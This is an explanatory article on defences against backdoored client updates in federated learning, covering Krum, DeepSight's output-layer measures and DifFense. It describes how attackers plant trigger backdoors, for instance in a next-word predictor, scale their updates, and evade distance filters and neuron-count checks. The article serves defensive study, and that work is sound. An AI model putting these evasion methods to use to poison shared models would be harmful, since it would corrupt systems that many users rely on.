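# Detecting Poisoned Neural Network Updates from Differences in Their Neurons and Outputs

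## Federated learning, backdoors and the problem of honest clients who differ

Federated learning trains one neural network on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the network on its own data and sends the trained copy to a server, which combines the copies into one network and sends that out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile devices in mind. With it, a keyboard app can learn to suggest the next word while people's messages stay on their phones.

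The same arrangement keeps the server from checking how a client trained. A dishonest client can return a copy with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that makes the network give an attacker's chosen output whenever a certain feature appears in the input. The server then combines that copy with the rest and sends the result to every client. Many defences look for such copies by measuring how far their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are from those of the other copies. In *DeepSight*, Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) proposed examining what individual neurons have learned and how the networks respond to inputs instead. They say they were the first to do this in federated learning.

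### One round of training

At the start of a round the server holds the global model, G, and sends it to n clients. Each client trains it further on private data and ends up with a local model: L₁ for the first client, L₂ for the second, and so on. The difference between a local model and the global model, L − G, is that client's update. It is a list of numbers, one for each weight, and often millions of entries long. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model:

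new G = G + (1/n) × [(L₁ − G) + (L₂ − G) + … + (Lₙ − G)]

Suppose that a single weight stands at 0.50 and that four clients return values of 0.54, 0.52, 0.46 and 0.56 for it. Their updates are +0.04, +0.02, −0.04 and +0.06. The negative update partly cancels the positive ones, so the average is +0.02 and the new value is 0.52.

The original algorithm gives more weight to clients with more data. Research on backdoors usually weights every client equally instead, because the server cannot check how much data a client has. Both Rieger and colleagues and *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) point out that a malicious client could overstate this amount.

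Clients' data are rarely alike. McMahan and colleagues describe uneven data, which most papers call "non-IID", as a defining characteristic of federated learning. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) describes several forms of unevenness. Clients may hold every label in different proportions, lack some labels, or hold examples of only one or two. In the keyboard case, people who write about the same topic will send similar updates, and someone with a very unusual vocabulary may send an update that resembles nobody else's. That person is still an honest client, and learning from such people is much of the reason for using federated learning.

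### Backdoors and triggers

The standard example comes from next-word prediction. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained a network on Reddit posts and treated each user as a client. Their attacker wanted the network to complete a particular sentence about pasta from Astoria with the word "delicious". In the version Rieger and colleagues use, the sentence begins "pasta from astoria tastes". Those words are the trigger, and the network should predict all other text as well as before. On a keyboard with many users, an attacker could promote a brand this way without anyone noticing.

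To plant the backdoor, the attacker takes ordinary passages, replaces the end of each with the trigger sentence and the chosen word, and trains the network to predict that last word. Similarly, one of the image backdoors that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested made a classifier label cars as birds if the wall behind them had vertical stripes. Other attackers add a small pattern of pixels to the picture. In a network that screens internet traffic for intrusions, the trigger can be traffic from a piece of malware, which the backdoored network then classifies as harmless.

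Two proportions describe the scale of an attack. The poisoned data rate is the share of a malicious client's training data that teaches the backdoor. For example, a client with 300 ordinary examples and 100 attack examples has a rate of 25%. The poisoned model rate is the share of submitted models that come from malicious clients. Most defences assume that this second rate stays below one half.

### What the attacker controls and what the server sees

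An attacker who has taken over a client controls its data, its training procedure and the weights it sends, and can change all of these from round to round. The attacker cannot control honest clients or the server's averaging. Some studies assume a weaker attacker who can only tamper with data, for instance by producing malware traffic while an intrusion detector is recording its "normal" training examples. Rieger and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the full defence, including its settings, whereas in the tests by Dao and colleagues the attacker does not know how the server aggregates updates.

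Control over the final weights matters because averaging is a mild defence. A backdoored update that makes up one hundredth of the average loses most of its effect, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the rest soon faded from the global model. They overcame this by multiplying the update before sending it. In the four-client example, an attacker who wants to move the weight from 0.50 to 0.90 needs a change of +0.40, so the attacker sends four times that, +1.60. If the other three updates nearly cancel, the average is close to +0.40. With a factor of 100, a single malicious client in a single round brought the global model to almost 100% accuracy on the backdoor task, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the same test, poisoning the data without multiplying the update failed.

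The server is assumed to receive every submitted model in full, so it can subtract the global model from each one, compare the results and run the networks on any input it can generate. It has no client data, and in most of the literature it is also assumed to lack a clean test set, since collecting one would defeat the purpose of keeping data private. Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that the server then cannot look for anomalies in individual submissions.

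### Why distance between weights misleads

The classic distance-based filter is Krum, a selection rule that Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). They proved that under plain averaging, one malicious client that knows the other updates can force any result. Choosing the update closest to all the others also fails, because several malicious clients can send extreme updates that drag the centre towards an accomplice. Krum therefore compares each update only with its nearest neighbours. If at most f of the n updates are malicious, the server sums the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then keeps the update with the lowest sum and discards the rest.

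Suppose there are seven updates, each reduced to a single number, and f is 2. Five honest clients send 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9, where the client at 9 has unusual data. Two malicious clients send 1.4 and 1.5. Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, and selects the update with the lowest score. The update at 1.5 has the lowest, 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.51, so Krum selects it. The best honest update, at 1, scores 1.41. The honest client at 9 scores 141.25, which makes it look by far the most suspicious. Krum therefore makes both of the errors that distance filters are prone to, rejecting an honest client for being different and accepting a malicious one whose update is close to the others.

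The proof that Krum works explicitly assumes that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution. Uneven data break that assumption, and Krum can then perform badly even without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give a simple example in which about half of the clients hold +1 and the rest hold −1. The true average is close to 0, but Krum must return either +1 or −1. They then trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 honest clients, on a dataset in which some digits were much rarer than others. Krum reached 97.95% accuracy when the clients' data were alike and 89.90% when they were uneven. Plain averaging reached 98.75% on the uneven data. According to the paper, accuracy below 90% on that dataset corresponds to a network that has learned only the two or three most common digits.

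They also propose fixing this by averaging the updates in small random groups before applying the rule. This makes the inputs more alike, but one malicious update contaminates its whole group.

An attacker can exploit the other error. As training converges, the models near the current global model have the most neighbours, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a backdoored model to stay close to it and submitted that model from every client they controlled. In a round with 1,000 participants, Krum was very likely to pick the backdoored model even when only a tiny fraction of clients were malicious. The attacker also doesn't need to multiply the update, because Krum doesn't average it with others. Choosing a rarer trigger can make the necessary update smaller. In the same study, the update needed for the pasta backdoor had a length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of 53.3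 when the sentence used "is", and 26.7 when it used the much rarer "tastes".

Dao and colleagues compared six detectors on moderately uneven image data and found that the best was a distance filter, a version of Krum that keeps several updates. However, they had told it how many malicious updates to expect in each round, which a real server would not know. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) describes a series of defences that still struggle to tell whether a deviation comes from uneven data or from a backdoor. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, list keeping malicious updates close to honest ones as a way to evade Krum and similar defences.

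### The attacker's trade-off

A distance filter measures how far an update lies from the rest. In DeepSight, Rieger and colleagues instead try to infer what kind of data could have produced the update, and they argue that this is possible.

A backdoor has to survive averaging, so the malicious local model must learn it well, which takes many attack examples. The backdoor task is also narrow, since the pasta backdoor consists of one short sentence, while ordinary text contains thousands of different words. At a poisoned data rate of 50%, half of the training labels belong to the five words of that sentence, out of a vocabulary of 50,000. Training on such data changes a few output neurons far more than the others. An honest client with unusual interests still writes many different words, so the changes in its model should be spread more widely. If so, the concentration of changes in a few output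 neurons distinguishes a strongly trained backdoor from unusual honest data.

The attacker can avoid the mark by using fewer attack examples or by mixing in more varied ones, but this weakens the backdoor in the local model, and honest updates then dilute it. Multiplying the update would restore its strength, but clipping prevents this. The server sets a limit S on the length of an update and scales any longer update down to length S. Rieger and colleagues set S to the median length of all the updates in the round. If that median is 1 and an attacker inflates an update to a length of 150, the server shrinks it back to 1, and as one update among 100 it moves the global model by at most 0.01. The server still needs the inspection to catch well-trained backdoors sent by many malicious clients, because their clipped updates all point the same way and add up.

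The attacker must therefore choose between a strong backdoor that the server can find and a weak one that does little. Rieger and colleagues call this the adversary's dilemma and credit the point to earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues. It is a hypothesis about how attacks behave, and the mathematics of neural networks doesn't guarantee it. A backdoor might be strong enough to survive averaging and clipping but faint enough to pass inspection. Rieger and colleagues looked for this middle range by varying the poisoned data rate and the complexity of the backdoor. Honest data can also be as narrow as a backdoor, as when each phone holds pictures of only its owner's face.

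Newer attacks cast doubt on the first step of the argument. Instead of fixing the trigger in advance, some attackers search for a pattern to which the global model already responds. In tests by Dao and colleagues, such triggers produced the attacker's label on up to 60% of images before any malicious training. A backdoor that uses such a trigger presumably needs less training, so it may leave fainter marks. Subramanian and colleagues defend a looser form of the hypothesis. They argue that an attacker who suppresses one sign of an effective backdoor can shift the evidence elsewhere, so a defence has to monitor several places at once.

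### How to measure success

Two measures describe the global model after a defence is applied. The attack success rate, which some papers call "backdoor accuracy", is the share of trigger inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. It can be above zero even without an attack, because some of a clean network's mistakes happen to match that output. In one image test by Rieger and colleagues, the rate was 11.2% with no attack. Main-task accuracy is the accuracy on ordinary inputs, and its normal level depends on the task. Rieger and colleagues' next-word predictor is right about 22.6% of the time without an attack.

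The other measures describe the filter's decisions about single models. A "positive" is a model that the filter rejects as malicious.

- True positive rate, or recall: the share of malicious models that the filter rejects.
- False positive rate: the share of honest models that it rejects.
- Precision: the share of rejected models that are malicious.
- Negative predictive value: the share of accepted models that are honest.

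The table shows these for a round with 100 models, 10 of them malicious. The Krum column follows the text-prediction test by Rieger and colleagues, in which Krum kept only one model, which was malicious. The other column shows an invented filter for comparison.

| | Krum | Invented filter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious models rejected | 9 | 9 |
| Malicious models accepted | 1 | 1 |
| Honest models rejected | 90 | 9 |
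| Honest models accepted | 0 | 81 |
| True positive rate | 9/10 = 90% | 9/10 = 90% |
| False positive rate | 90/90 = 100% | 9/90 = 10% |
| Precision | 9/99 = 9.1% | 9/18 = 50% |
| Negative predictive value | 0/1 = 0% | 81/82 = 98.8% |

Both filters catch nine of the ten malicious models, so their true positive rates are equal. But under Krum, the malicious model it missed became the entire global model, and the attack success rate was 100%. Under the invented filter, the missed model would be one of 82, and clipping and averaging might well suppress its effect.

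Precision also depends on how common malicious clients are. If only 2 of the 100 models were malicious and the invented filter kept the same true and false positive rates, its precision would fall from 50% to about 16%. In a round with no malicious clients, every rejection is an error and precision is not a useful measure, so Dao and colleagues use the false positive rate instead.

In practice, defences often have high false positive rates, which can reduce the model's accuracy. In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on uneven data with 20 clients, four of them malicious. A cut-down version of the filter Snowball caught nearly every malicious model but also rejected about 88% of the honest ones. On a dataset with 100 kinds of object, main-task accuracy was about 45% with that filter, compared with about 70% with plain averaging.

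## Reading a client's training labels from changes in the output layer

The argument that a strong backdoor leaves a mark depends on a link between the labels in a client's training data and the changes in particular output neurons. This link follows from the standard rule for training classifiers. In DeepSight, Rieger and colleagues use it by counting the output neurons in each local model that changed substantially compared with the one that changed most. A low count suggests that the client trained mostly on a few labels.

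### What one training example does

The output layer has one neuron for each of P possible labels. Each neuron takes the values that the previous layer produces for an input, a₁, a₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results together with a constant called the bias. This gives the neuron's score, q. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

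pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / [exp(q₁) + exp(q₂) + … + exp(q_P)]

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct label y. The loss is zero when p_y is 1 and grows as p_y falls. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight.

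The loss can be rewritten as −q_y + log[exp(q₁) + … + exp(q_P)]. With respect to the score qᵢ, the slope of the first term is −1 for the correct label and 0 for every other label. The slope of the second term is pᵢ. Together they give:

- slope for the correct label: pᵢ − 1
- slope for any other label: pᵢ

Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) point out in *iDLG* that the slope is always negative for the correct label and positive for all others. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the positive slopes together are as large as the negative one. In an untrained network with ten labels, every probability is about 0.1, so the slope is about −0.9 for the correct label and +0.1 for each of the other nine.

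A neuron's bias changes in proportion to this slope, and each weight changes in proportion to the slope times the value a that it multiplies. Every output neuron receives the same values of a, so after a single example the neuron for the correct label has changed nine times as much as any other.

Zhao and colleagues used the signs of the slopes in the output layer to recover the label of a private training example. Their method was correct in all 1,000 runs on each of three image datasets, one of which had 5,749 labels. It needs the slopes for each example separately, but a client in federated learning normally sends only the total change after many steps on many examples, and some of the changes cancel out.

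### What a whole dataset does

Averaging the slopes over all of a client's examples shows how much cancels. If Dᵢ is the share of examples with label i, and η is the learning rate (the size of the training steps), one step on the full dataset gives:

change in bias i = η × (Dᵢ − average pᵢ)

In the untrained ten-label network, the average probability is 0.1 for every label. The bias changes by +0.5η for a label that makes up 60% of the data, by −0.1η for an absent label, and not at all for a label with a share of exactly 10%. The changes to the weights cancel less completely, because examples with different labels produce different values in the previous layer. Even a client with perfectly balanced data therefore changes the weights of every output neuron.

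Chen and Vikalo (2023), in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling*, derived a version for R passes through the data:

expected change in bias i = ηR × [Dᵢ × (e₁ + … + e_P) − eᵢ]

Here eᵢ is the average probability that the network gives to label i on examples with other labels. In an untrained network each eᵢ is 1/P, and the expression in square brackets becomes Dᵢ − 1/P.

Rieger and colleagues cite *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) for the claim that the correct label's neuron changes most. On handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues found that training on a label increased the weights leading to its own neuron by about 3.00 on average and reduced those leading to other neurons by about 0.25. They also observed the cancellation, which they call "offset". If only a few clients hold a label, the many small decreases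 caused by other labels can outweigh the increase.

Both formulas depend on the network's current predictions as well as on the labels. A label stands out in the output layer's changes when it occurs in the data more often than the network predicts it. Even a common label causes little change if the network already predicts it about as often as it occurs.

This should help the server find backdoors in a well-trained network. One example is the backdoor that makes a classifier label cars in front of a striped wall as birds. The global model might give such a picture a probability of 0.95 for "car", 0.01 for "bird" and 0.005 for each of eight other labels.

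| Output neuron | Slope if the client labels the picture "car" | Slope if the client labels it "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Car | −0.05 | +0.95 |
| Bird | +0.01 | −0.99 |
| Each of the other eight | +0.005 | +0.005 |

The attack example moves the "bird" neuron about 20 times as far as the honest example moves the "car" neuron. It also moves two neurons strongly and leaves the rest almost unchanged. The difference between the two examples is smaller if the global model already responds to the attacker's trigger. If "bird" starts with a probability of 0.60, for instance, its slope is only −0.40. An honest client will also cause large changes if the global model often gets its pictures wrong.

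Recovering the exact label shares becomes harder as training goes on. In *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (Chen and Vikalo, 2024), the server estimates how many examples of each label a client used by finding the counts that best explain the changes in the biases. With an untrained network, it identified at least 99.6% of the labels correctly after one pass through the data and at least 90% after ten. Once the global model had reached 80% accuracy, it identified about 80% of the labels correctly. Correct predictions produce only small gradients, so noise has a larger effect on the estimate.

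That method also needs some real examples of each label. *Fed-Listing* (2026), one of several privacy attacks that infer clients' label shares from the output layer, needs them too. *Whispers of Data* (2025) describes earlier attacks of this kind. The server in DeepSight has no real examples, so it uses a rougher measurement.

These calculations all assume plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular alternative, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so the changes are no longer proportional to the slopes. It tends to make large and small steps more alike, which would presumably make the differences between output neurons less clear. However, in tests with Adam, Chen and Vikalo's client-sampling method still distinguished clients with balanced data from those with unbalanced data.

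### Update energy and NEUP

Rieger and colleagues first calculate an update energy, E, for each output neuron. It is the sum of the absolute changes in that neuron's bias and weights between the global model and the local model:

Eᵢ = |change in bias i| + sum of |change in each weight leading to neuron i|

For example, if the bias changes by +0.1 and three weights change by +0.3, −0.2 and 0, the energy is 0.6. In the next-word predictor, each output neuron has 200 weights and one bias, so its energy is the sum of 201 absolute changes. Because the energy ignores the direction of each change, a neuron that training pushed down strongly, such as "car" in the backdoor example, counts as much as one that it pushed up.

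The normalised update energy, or NEUP, is the neuron's share of the total after squaring:

NEUPᵢ = Eᵢ² / (E₁² + E₂² + … + E_P²)

The NEUPs of a model add up to 1. Squaring makes large energies stand out, since a neuron with twice the energy of another has four times its NEUP. Dividing by the total lets the server compare models whose updates differ in size. According to Rieger and colleagues, an attacker could otherwise submit one model with enormous energies to make the other poisoned models look more like the honest ones.

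They also prove that multiplying an update by any number λ other than zero leaves its NEUPs unchanged. Multiplication by λ multiplies every change in the output layer by λ, and therefore every energy by |λ|. Each squared energy grows by a factor of λ², and so does their sum:

λ²Eᵢ² / (λ²E₁² + … + λ²E_P²) = Eᵢ² / (E₁² + … + E_P²)

An attacker who multiplies an update by 100 so that averaging doesn't dilute it therefore doesn't change its NEUPs. Clipping also rescales the update, so the server gets the same NEUPs whether it clips the update before or after inspecting it.

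The proof covers only multiplying the whole output layer by one number. An attacker who controls the final weights can also change some neurons more than others, or leave the output layer as it was and train only the earlier layers. Rieger and colleagues tested the last option on network traffic, with 90% of the data poisoned and up to 100,000 passes through the data, and the local model didn't learn the backdoor.

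### Threshold exceedings

The next step is to count the neurons with a large NEUP. For each local model, the server sets a threshold at a fraction f of that model's largest NEUP:

f = max(0.01, 1/P)

A model's threshold exceedings is the number of its NEUPs above the threshold. With 100 or more labels, f is 1%. With fewer labels, f is higher, because otherwise every neuron might exceed the threshold.

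The server then labels a model suspicious if its count is below a cut-off, which is half the median count of all the local models in the round. This follows the paper's written description, but its algorithm also includes counts equal to the cut-off. The difference could matter with ten labels. If the median is 10, a model with a count of 5 is suspicious only under the algorithm.

The definition can be simplified. Within one model, every NEUP has the same denominator, so the denominator cancels out of the comparison:

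NEUPᵢ > f × largest NEUP

Eᵢ² > f × (largest E)²

Eᵢ > √f × largest E

The count is therefore the number of neurons whose energy is more than √f times the largest energy. The factor √f is 10% with 100 or more labels, 32% with ten and 71% with two. Normalisation doesn't affect this count, but it matters when DeepSight's server groups models with similar NEUPs.

The simpler form also makes the measurement's weak points easier to see. On a task with many labels, an attacker would only have to raise the energies of enough other neurons to just over a tenth of the largest energy. Energy adds up absolute changes, so many tiny changes to a neuron's weights can do this just as well as a few large ones.

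For a classifier with two labels, the count contains no information under plain gradient descent. The two slopes are always equal and opposite, so both neurons have the same energy and every model has a count of 2.

### An example with ten labels

Suppose a classifier has ten labels, so f is 0.1. One client sends an update in which all ten neurons have energies between 4 and 6. Another client sends an update in which one neuron has an energy of 20, one has 8, and the other eight have 2 each.

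| | Evenly spread changes | Concentrated changes |
|---|---|---|
| Energies | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 20, 8, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Sum of squared energies | 254 | 496 |
| Largest NEUP | 36/254 = 0.142 | 400/496 = 0.806 |
| Threshold (0.1 × largest NEUP) | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| Remaining NEUPs | 0.063 to 0.142 | 0.129, and eight of 0.008 |
| Threshold exceedings | 10 | 2 |

The shortcut gives the same result. For the evenly spread update, the threshold is an energy of 0.316 × 6 = 1.9, and all ten neurons exceed it. For the concentrated update, the threshold is 0.316 × 20 = 6.3, and only the neurons at 20 and 8 exceed it. If most models in the round have a count of 10, the cut-off is 5, so the server labels the concentrated update suspicious because its count is 2.

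The example also shows why f has to be higher when there are few labels. With f at 1%, a neuron in the concentrated update would need an energy of just over 2 to count. If the eight small energies had been 2.1, all ten neurons would count and the update would look ordinary.

### Honest clients with few labels

An honest client can produce almost the same concentrated update. For example, a client's photos might be 60% dogs, 30% cats and 10% split equally among eight other labels. In an untrained network, the change in each bias is proportional to the label's share minus 0.1, which is +0.5 for dogs, +0.2 for cats and −0.0875 for each of the other labels. Multiplied by 40, these values have sizes of 20 for dogs, 8 for cats and 3.5 for each of the others.

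If the previous layer's values are similar for all the photos, the weights change in the same proportions, and so do the energies. The small energies are larger than in the earlier example but still below 6.3, so the count is again 2. In a round where most clients have varied photos, the server labels this honest client suspicious.

The count therefore measures how concentrated the labels are. Inferring from it whether the client is malicious requires assuming that honest clients' data are varied enough, at least compared with an attacker's.

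Chen and Vikalo use a similar signal in a setting without attackers. From the changes in the output layer's biases, their server estimates how evenly each client's labels are distributed. Early in training, it selects clients with balanced data more often because their updates tend to be more useful. In one test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos with ten labels, most clients had extremely unbalanced data. With this selection, the global model reached 60% accuracy after 123 rounds, compared with 898 rounds when the server selected clients at random. This is good evidence that the output layer reveals concentrated data, including when clients are honest.

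The cut-off at half the median gives honest clients some protection because it adapts to the round. If most clients have few labels, the median is low and a low count is no longer unusual. A minority of attackers can't move the median far. For example, in a round with 70 honest models and 30 malicious ones that all have very low counts, the median lies between the 20th and 21st lowest honest counts.

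But the same adjustment can hide an attack. Rieger and colleagues tested an extreme case on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients that each held a single label. The setup resembles face recognition on phones, although they note that other methods may suit that task better. Twenty of the clients were malicious, and the filter accepted all of their poisoned models along with the honest ones.

| | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
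|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| Attack, no defence | 100.0% | 76.6% |
| Attack, DeepSight | 0.0% | 91.9% |

The defence's later layers, which include clipping, stopped the attack without help from the filter. Rieger and colleagues attribute the absence of false alarms to the adaptive cut-off. The cut-off probably also explains why the poisoned models passed the filter. In an untrained ten-label network, a client whose data has a single label changes that label's neuron nine times as much as any other, which gives a count of 1. The count can't be lower, because the neuron with the largest energy always passes its own threshold. If the median is also 1, the cut-off is 0.5, so the server can't flag any model as suspicious.

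### Choosing the threshold factor

Rieger and colleagues also varied the factor f between 0 and about 0.06 in a test on network traffic from household devices, with 70 honest and 30 malicious models. They chose 0.01 for the defence.

Lowering the factor f lets more neurons pass the threshold. This mainly raises the counts of poisoned models, because most of the relevant neurons in honest models already pass. The two groups' counts become more alike, so the filter misses more poisoned models. When f is zero, every neuron that changed at all passes.

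A higher factor mainly lowers the counts of honest models, so at first the filter wrongly rejects more of them. At a factor of about 0.05, a neuron needs more than about 22% of the largest energy to count, instead of 10%. Above that factor, the counts of so many honest models have fallen that the median falls too, and the cut-off falls with it. The false positive rate then drops again, but the filter soon begins to miss poisoned models.

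The test supports 0.01 as a reasonable choice for this kind of traffic. It doesn't show that the same value suits photos or text, where the number of labels and their normal frequencies are very different.

Even on network traffic, honest and poisoned models could differ only slightly. Rieger and colleagues tested the defence on 24 types of device. For one of them, the Ednet Gateway, which collects readings from household sensors, the filter accepted every model, though a quarter were malicious. The attack still had a success rate of 0%, compared with 100% without a defence.

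The paper's explanation is that most of the poisoned models had counts slightly above the cut-off. But it gives their average count as 27.75, which is below the cut-off of 29. The honest models averaged 57, which makes a cut-off of about 29 plausible. The explanation could still be true if most of the poisoned models were just above 29 and a few much lower counts pulled the average down. For example, counts of 30, 30, 30 and 21 average 27.75. One of the published figures could also be wrong. If they are roughly right, the poisoned models had on average about half as many threshold exceedings as the honest ones, which put them almost exactly at the cut-off.

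## Comparing what the submitted networks output on random, crafted and planted inputs

NEUPs and threshold exceedings depend only on the weights of the output layer. The server can also run each local model and compare the outputs, which depend on every layer. It has no client data to run the models on, so Rieger and colleagues use random inputs. Other researchers alter a few real pictures until the submitted models give different outputs for them, or train the global model on an extra task and check which clients' models can still do it.

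### Division differences

Rieger and colleagues call their measurement the division difference, or DDif. The server calculates it for each local model as follows:

1. Generate 20,000 random inputs.
2. Run the global model and the local model on each input, and record the probability that each model gives to every label.
3. For each input and label, divide the local model's probability by the global model's.
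4. For each label, average these ratios over all the inputs.

If s₁, s₂ and so on are the random inputs, the DDif for label i is:

DDifᵢ = (1/20,000) × [L(s₁)ᵢ / G(s₁)ᵢ + L(s₂)ᵢ / G(s₂)ᵢ + … ]

Here L(s)ᵢ and G(s)ᵢ are the probabilities that the local and global models assign to label i on input s. Each local model gets one DDif per label, or about 50,000 for the next-word predictor. The server repeats the calculation with two more sets of random inputs, each generated from a different seed (the number that starts a random-number generator). All local models receive the same inputs.

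The server uses DDifs to group models that probably learned from similar data. It doesn't treat a high DDif as a sign of an attack.

### Why meaningless inputs are enough

Neither model can make a sensible prediction about random noise. The comparison works because training on a label also raises that label's probability on unrelated inputs. The biases show this most simply, because a neuron adds its bias to its score whatever the input is. Suppose that training changes only the biases, and that bias i changes by Δᵢ. On any input, the ratio of the new probability to the old one is:

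new pᵢ / old pᵢ = exp(Δᵢ) / [p₁ × exp(Δ₁) + … + p_P × exp(Δ_P)]

The part in square brackets is the same for every label, so the label whose bias rose most has the highest ratio on every input. If the bias for "bird" rises by 0.7 and the others stay the same, the probability of "bird" relative to any other label about doubles, whether the input is noise or a photo.

The weights can have a similar effect. In many image networks, the second-to-last layer's values are never negative, so larger weights raise a neuron's score on most inputs. Rieger and colleagues expect the rise to be strongest for a backdoor's target label, because the attacker needs many examples with that label.

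The table gives an invented example with three labels and only two random inputs. The malicious client's backdoor makes the network answer "bird".

| | Car | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, global model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Input 1, local model | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Ratio | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Input 2, global model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Input 2, local model | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
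| Ratio | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| DDif (average ratio) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 2.15 |

The local model still prefers "car" for the first input and "dog" for the second, but the DDif for "bird" is clearly higher than the others. A second client with the same backdoor should get similar DDifs, while a client with varied data should get values closer to 1. An honest client with mostly bird photos could also get a high value for "bird", so DDifs alone can't identify an attacker. In DeepSight's text-prediction test, a filter that only grouped models by their DDifs caught no poisoned models.

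Unlike NEUPs, DDifs change when an attacker multiplies the update. In the bias example, the original update makes "bird" twice as likely relative to the other labels, and tripling the update makes it about eight times as likely. The DeepSight paper says that scaling doesn't affect DDifs, but the theorem it cites for this is about NEUPs.

### Very small probabilities

A ratio can be very large if the global model's probability is close to zero. Suppose the global model gives a label a probability of one in 100 million on one random input, and the local model gives it one in 5,000. The ratio is 20,000, although both probabilities are tiny. If the ratio is exactly 1 on the other 19,999 inputs, the DDif is still almost 2, about what it would be if the label's probability had doubled on every input.

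Random inputs probably make such cases more common. *Coward* (2025), a paper on another backdoor detector, points out that networks tend to assign unfamiliar inputs to arbitrary labels with high confidence, which leaves very little probability for the other labels. With 50,000 possible words, each word would get only 0.00002 even if the probability were split equally.

The three repetitions offer some protection, because a single outlier input affects only one of the three sets. They don't help if the global model gives a label a tiny probability on nearly all random inputs. That label's DDifs would then be large and unstable in every set and could dominate the comparison between models.

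If a probability is small enough, a computer rounds it to zero and the division fails. The published formula has no safeguard against this. A server could add a small constant to both probabilities, or average the logarithms of the ratios so that a single large ratio counts for less.

### Crafted inputs that make the models disagree

Honest and malicious models may produce similar outputs on a random input. *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (Kim, Chen and Koushanfar, 2022) instead searches for inputs on which the submitted models differ. Differential testing is an established way to find software bugs, in which testers give the same input to several programs that should do the same job and investigate any disagreement. *FedDefender* (2023) also applies differential testing to federated learning.

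Kim and colleagues call their defence DifFense. The server starts with a few correctly labelled pictures. For each label, it repeats these steps 20 times:

1. Run every submitted model on the pictures with that label, and average each model's output probabilities over them.
2. Reduce each model's average to two numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the models vary most.
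3. Split the models into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places each point with the nearer of two centres.
4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that moves the two centres further apart.

The last step uses the same kind of calculation as training, but it adjusts the picture instead of the network's weights.

The server then scores each model in the smaller group with the distance between the two centres, and each model in the larger group with twice that group's standard deviation. It averages each model's scores over the labels, so a model that is often in a small, distant group has a high average.

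To decide which averages are too high, the server uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. It finds the median score, calculates how far each model is from it, and takes the median of those distances. The usual test compares each model's distance with the MAD. This can fail here because more than half of the models may have the same score, which makes the MAD zero. Kim and colleagues therefore add a second value:

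MAD₂ = (share of models with distances up to MAD) × MAD + (share above MAD) × (median of the distances above MAD)

The server rejects a model if its distance is greater than MAD and more than three times MAD₂.

Suppose nine of ten models score 0.2 and one scores 0.9. The median is 0.2 and the MAD is zero. MAD₂ is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The unusual model is 0.7 from the median, which is ten times MAD₂, so the server rejects it.

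The ratio would also be ten if the unusual model scored 0.21, because its distance appears in both numbers and cancels out. If k of K models form the same smaller group for every label, the ratio is K/k. With ten models, the server rejects a group of three (10/3 = 3.3) but accepts a group of four (10/4 = 2.5), however far apart the groups are. The defence assumes only that most clients are honest, but in this case it fails once a third of the submitted models are malicious.

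The same calculation helps explain false alarms. K-means always produces two groups, even if every client is honest. If the server has pictures with only one label, it rejects any group with fewer than a third of the models. With more labels, honest models can move between the groups, and a model that is always in the smaller one stands out. In the published tests, the filter rejected 8.87% of honest models when the pictures all had the same label and 4.43% when they covered ten labels.

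### How well differential testing worked

In these tests, the server chose ten of 50 clients in each round, and the clients' data were mildly uneven. The server used 20 pictures in most tests. The table shows one test on CIFAR-10, with a backdoor that made the network label certain unusual cars as aeroplanes. The values are the highest attack success rates after main-task accuracy reached 85%.

| Defence | 1 malicious client | 2 malicious clients | 3 malicious clients |
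|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Krum, keeping several updates | 34.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Median of each weight | 45.9% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| DifFense | 10.5% | 11.9% | 15.5% |

DifFense rejected every malicious model and fewer than 7% of the honest ones. With plain averaging and one malicious client, the attack success rate averaged 14.85% over the whole run, because the server chose that client in only about one round in five. The highest attack success rate is therefore a better measure of the danger than the average. Since DifFense let no malicious model through, the remaining 10–16% attack success rate presumably comes from the network's ordinary mistakes. The backdoor test used altered copies of only 15 pictures, so a few mistakes would be enough to produce that rate.

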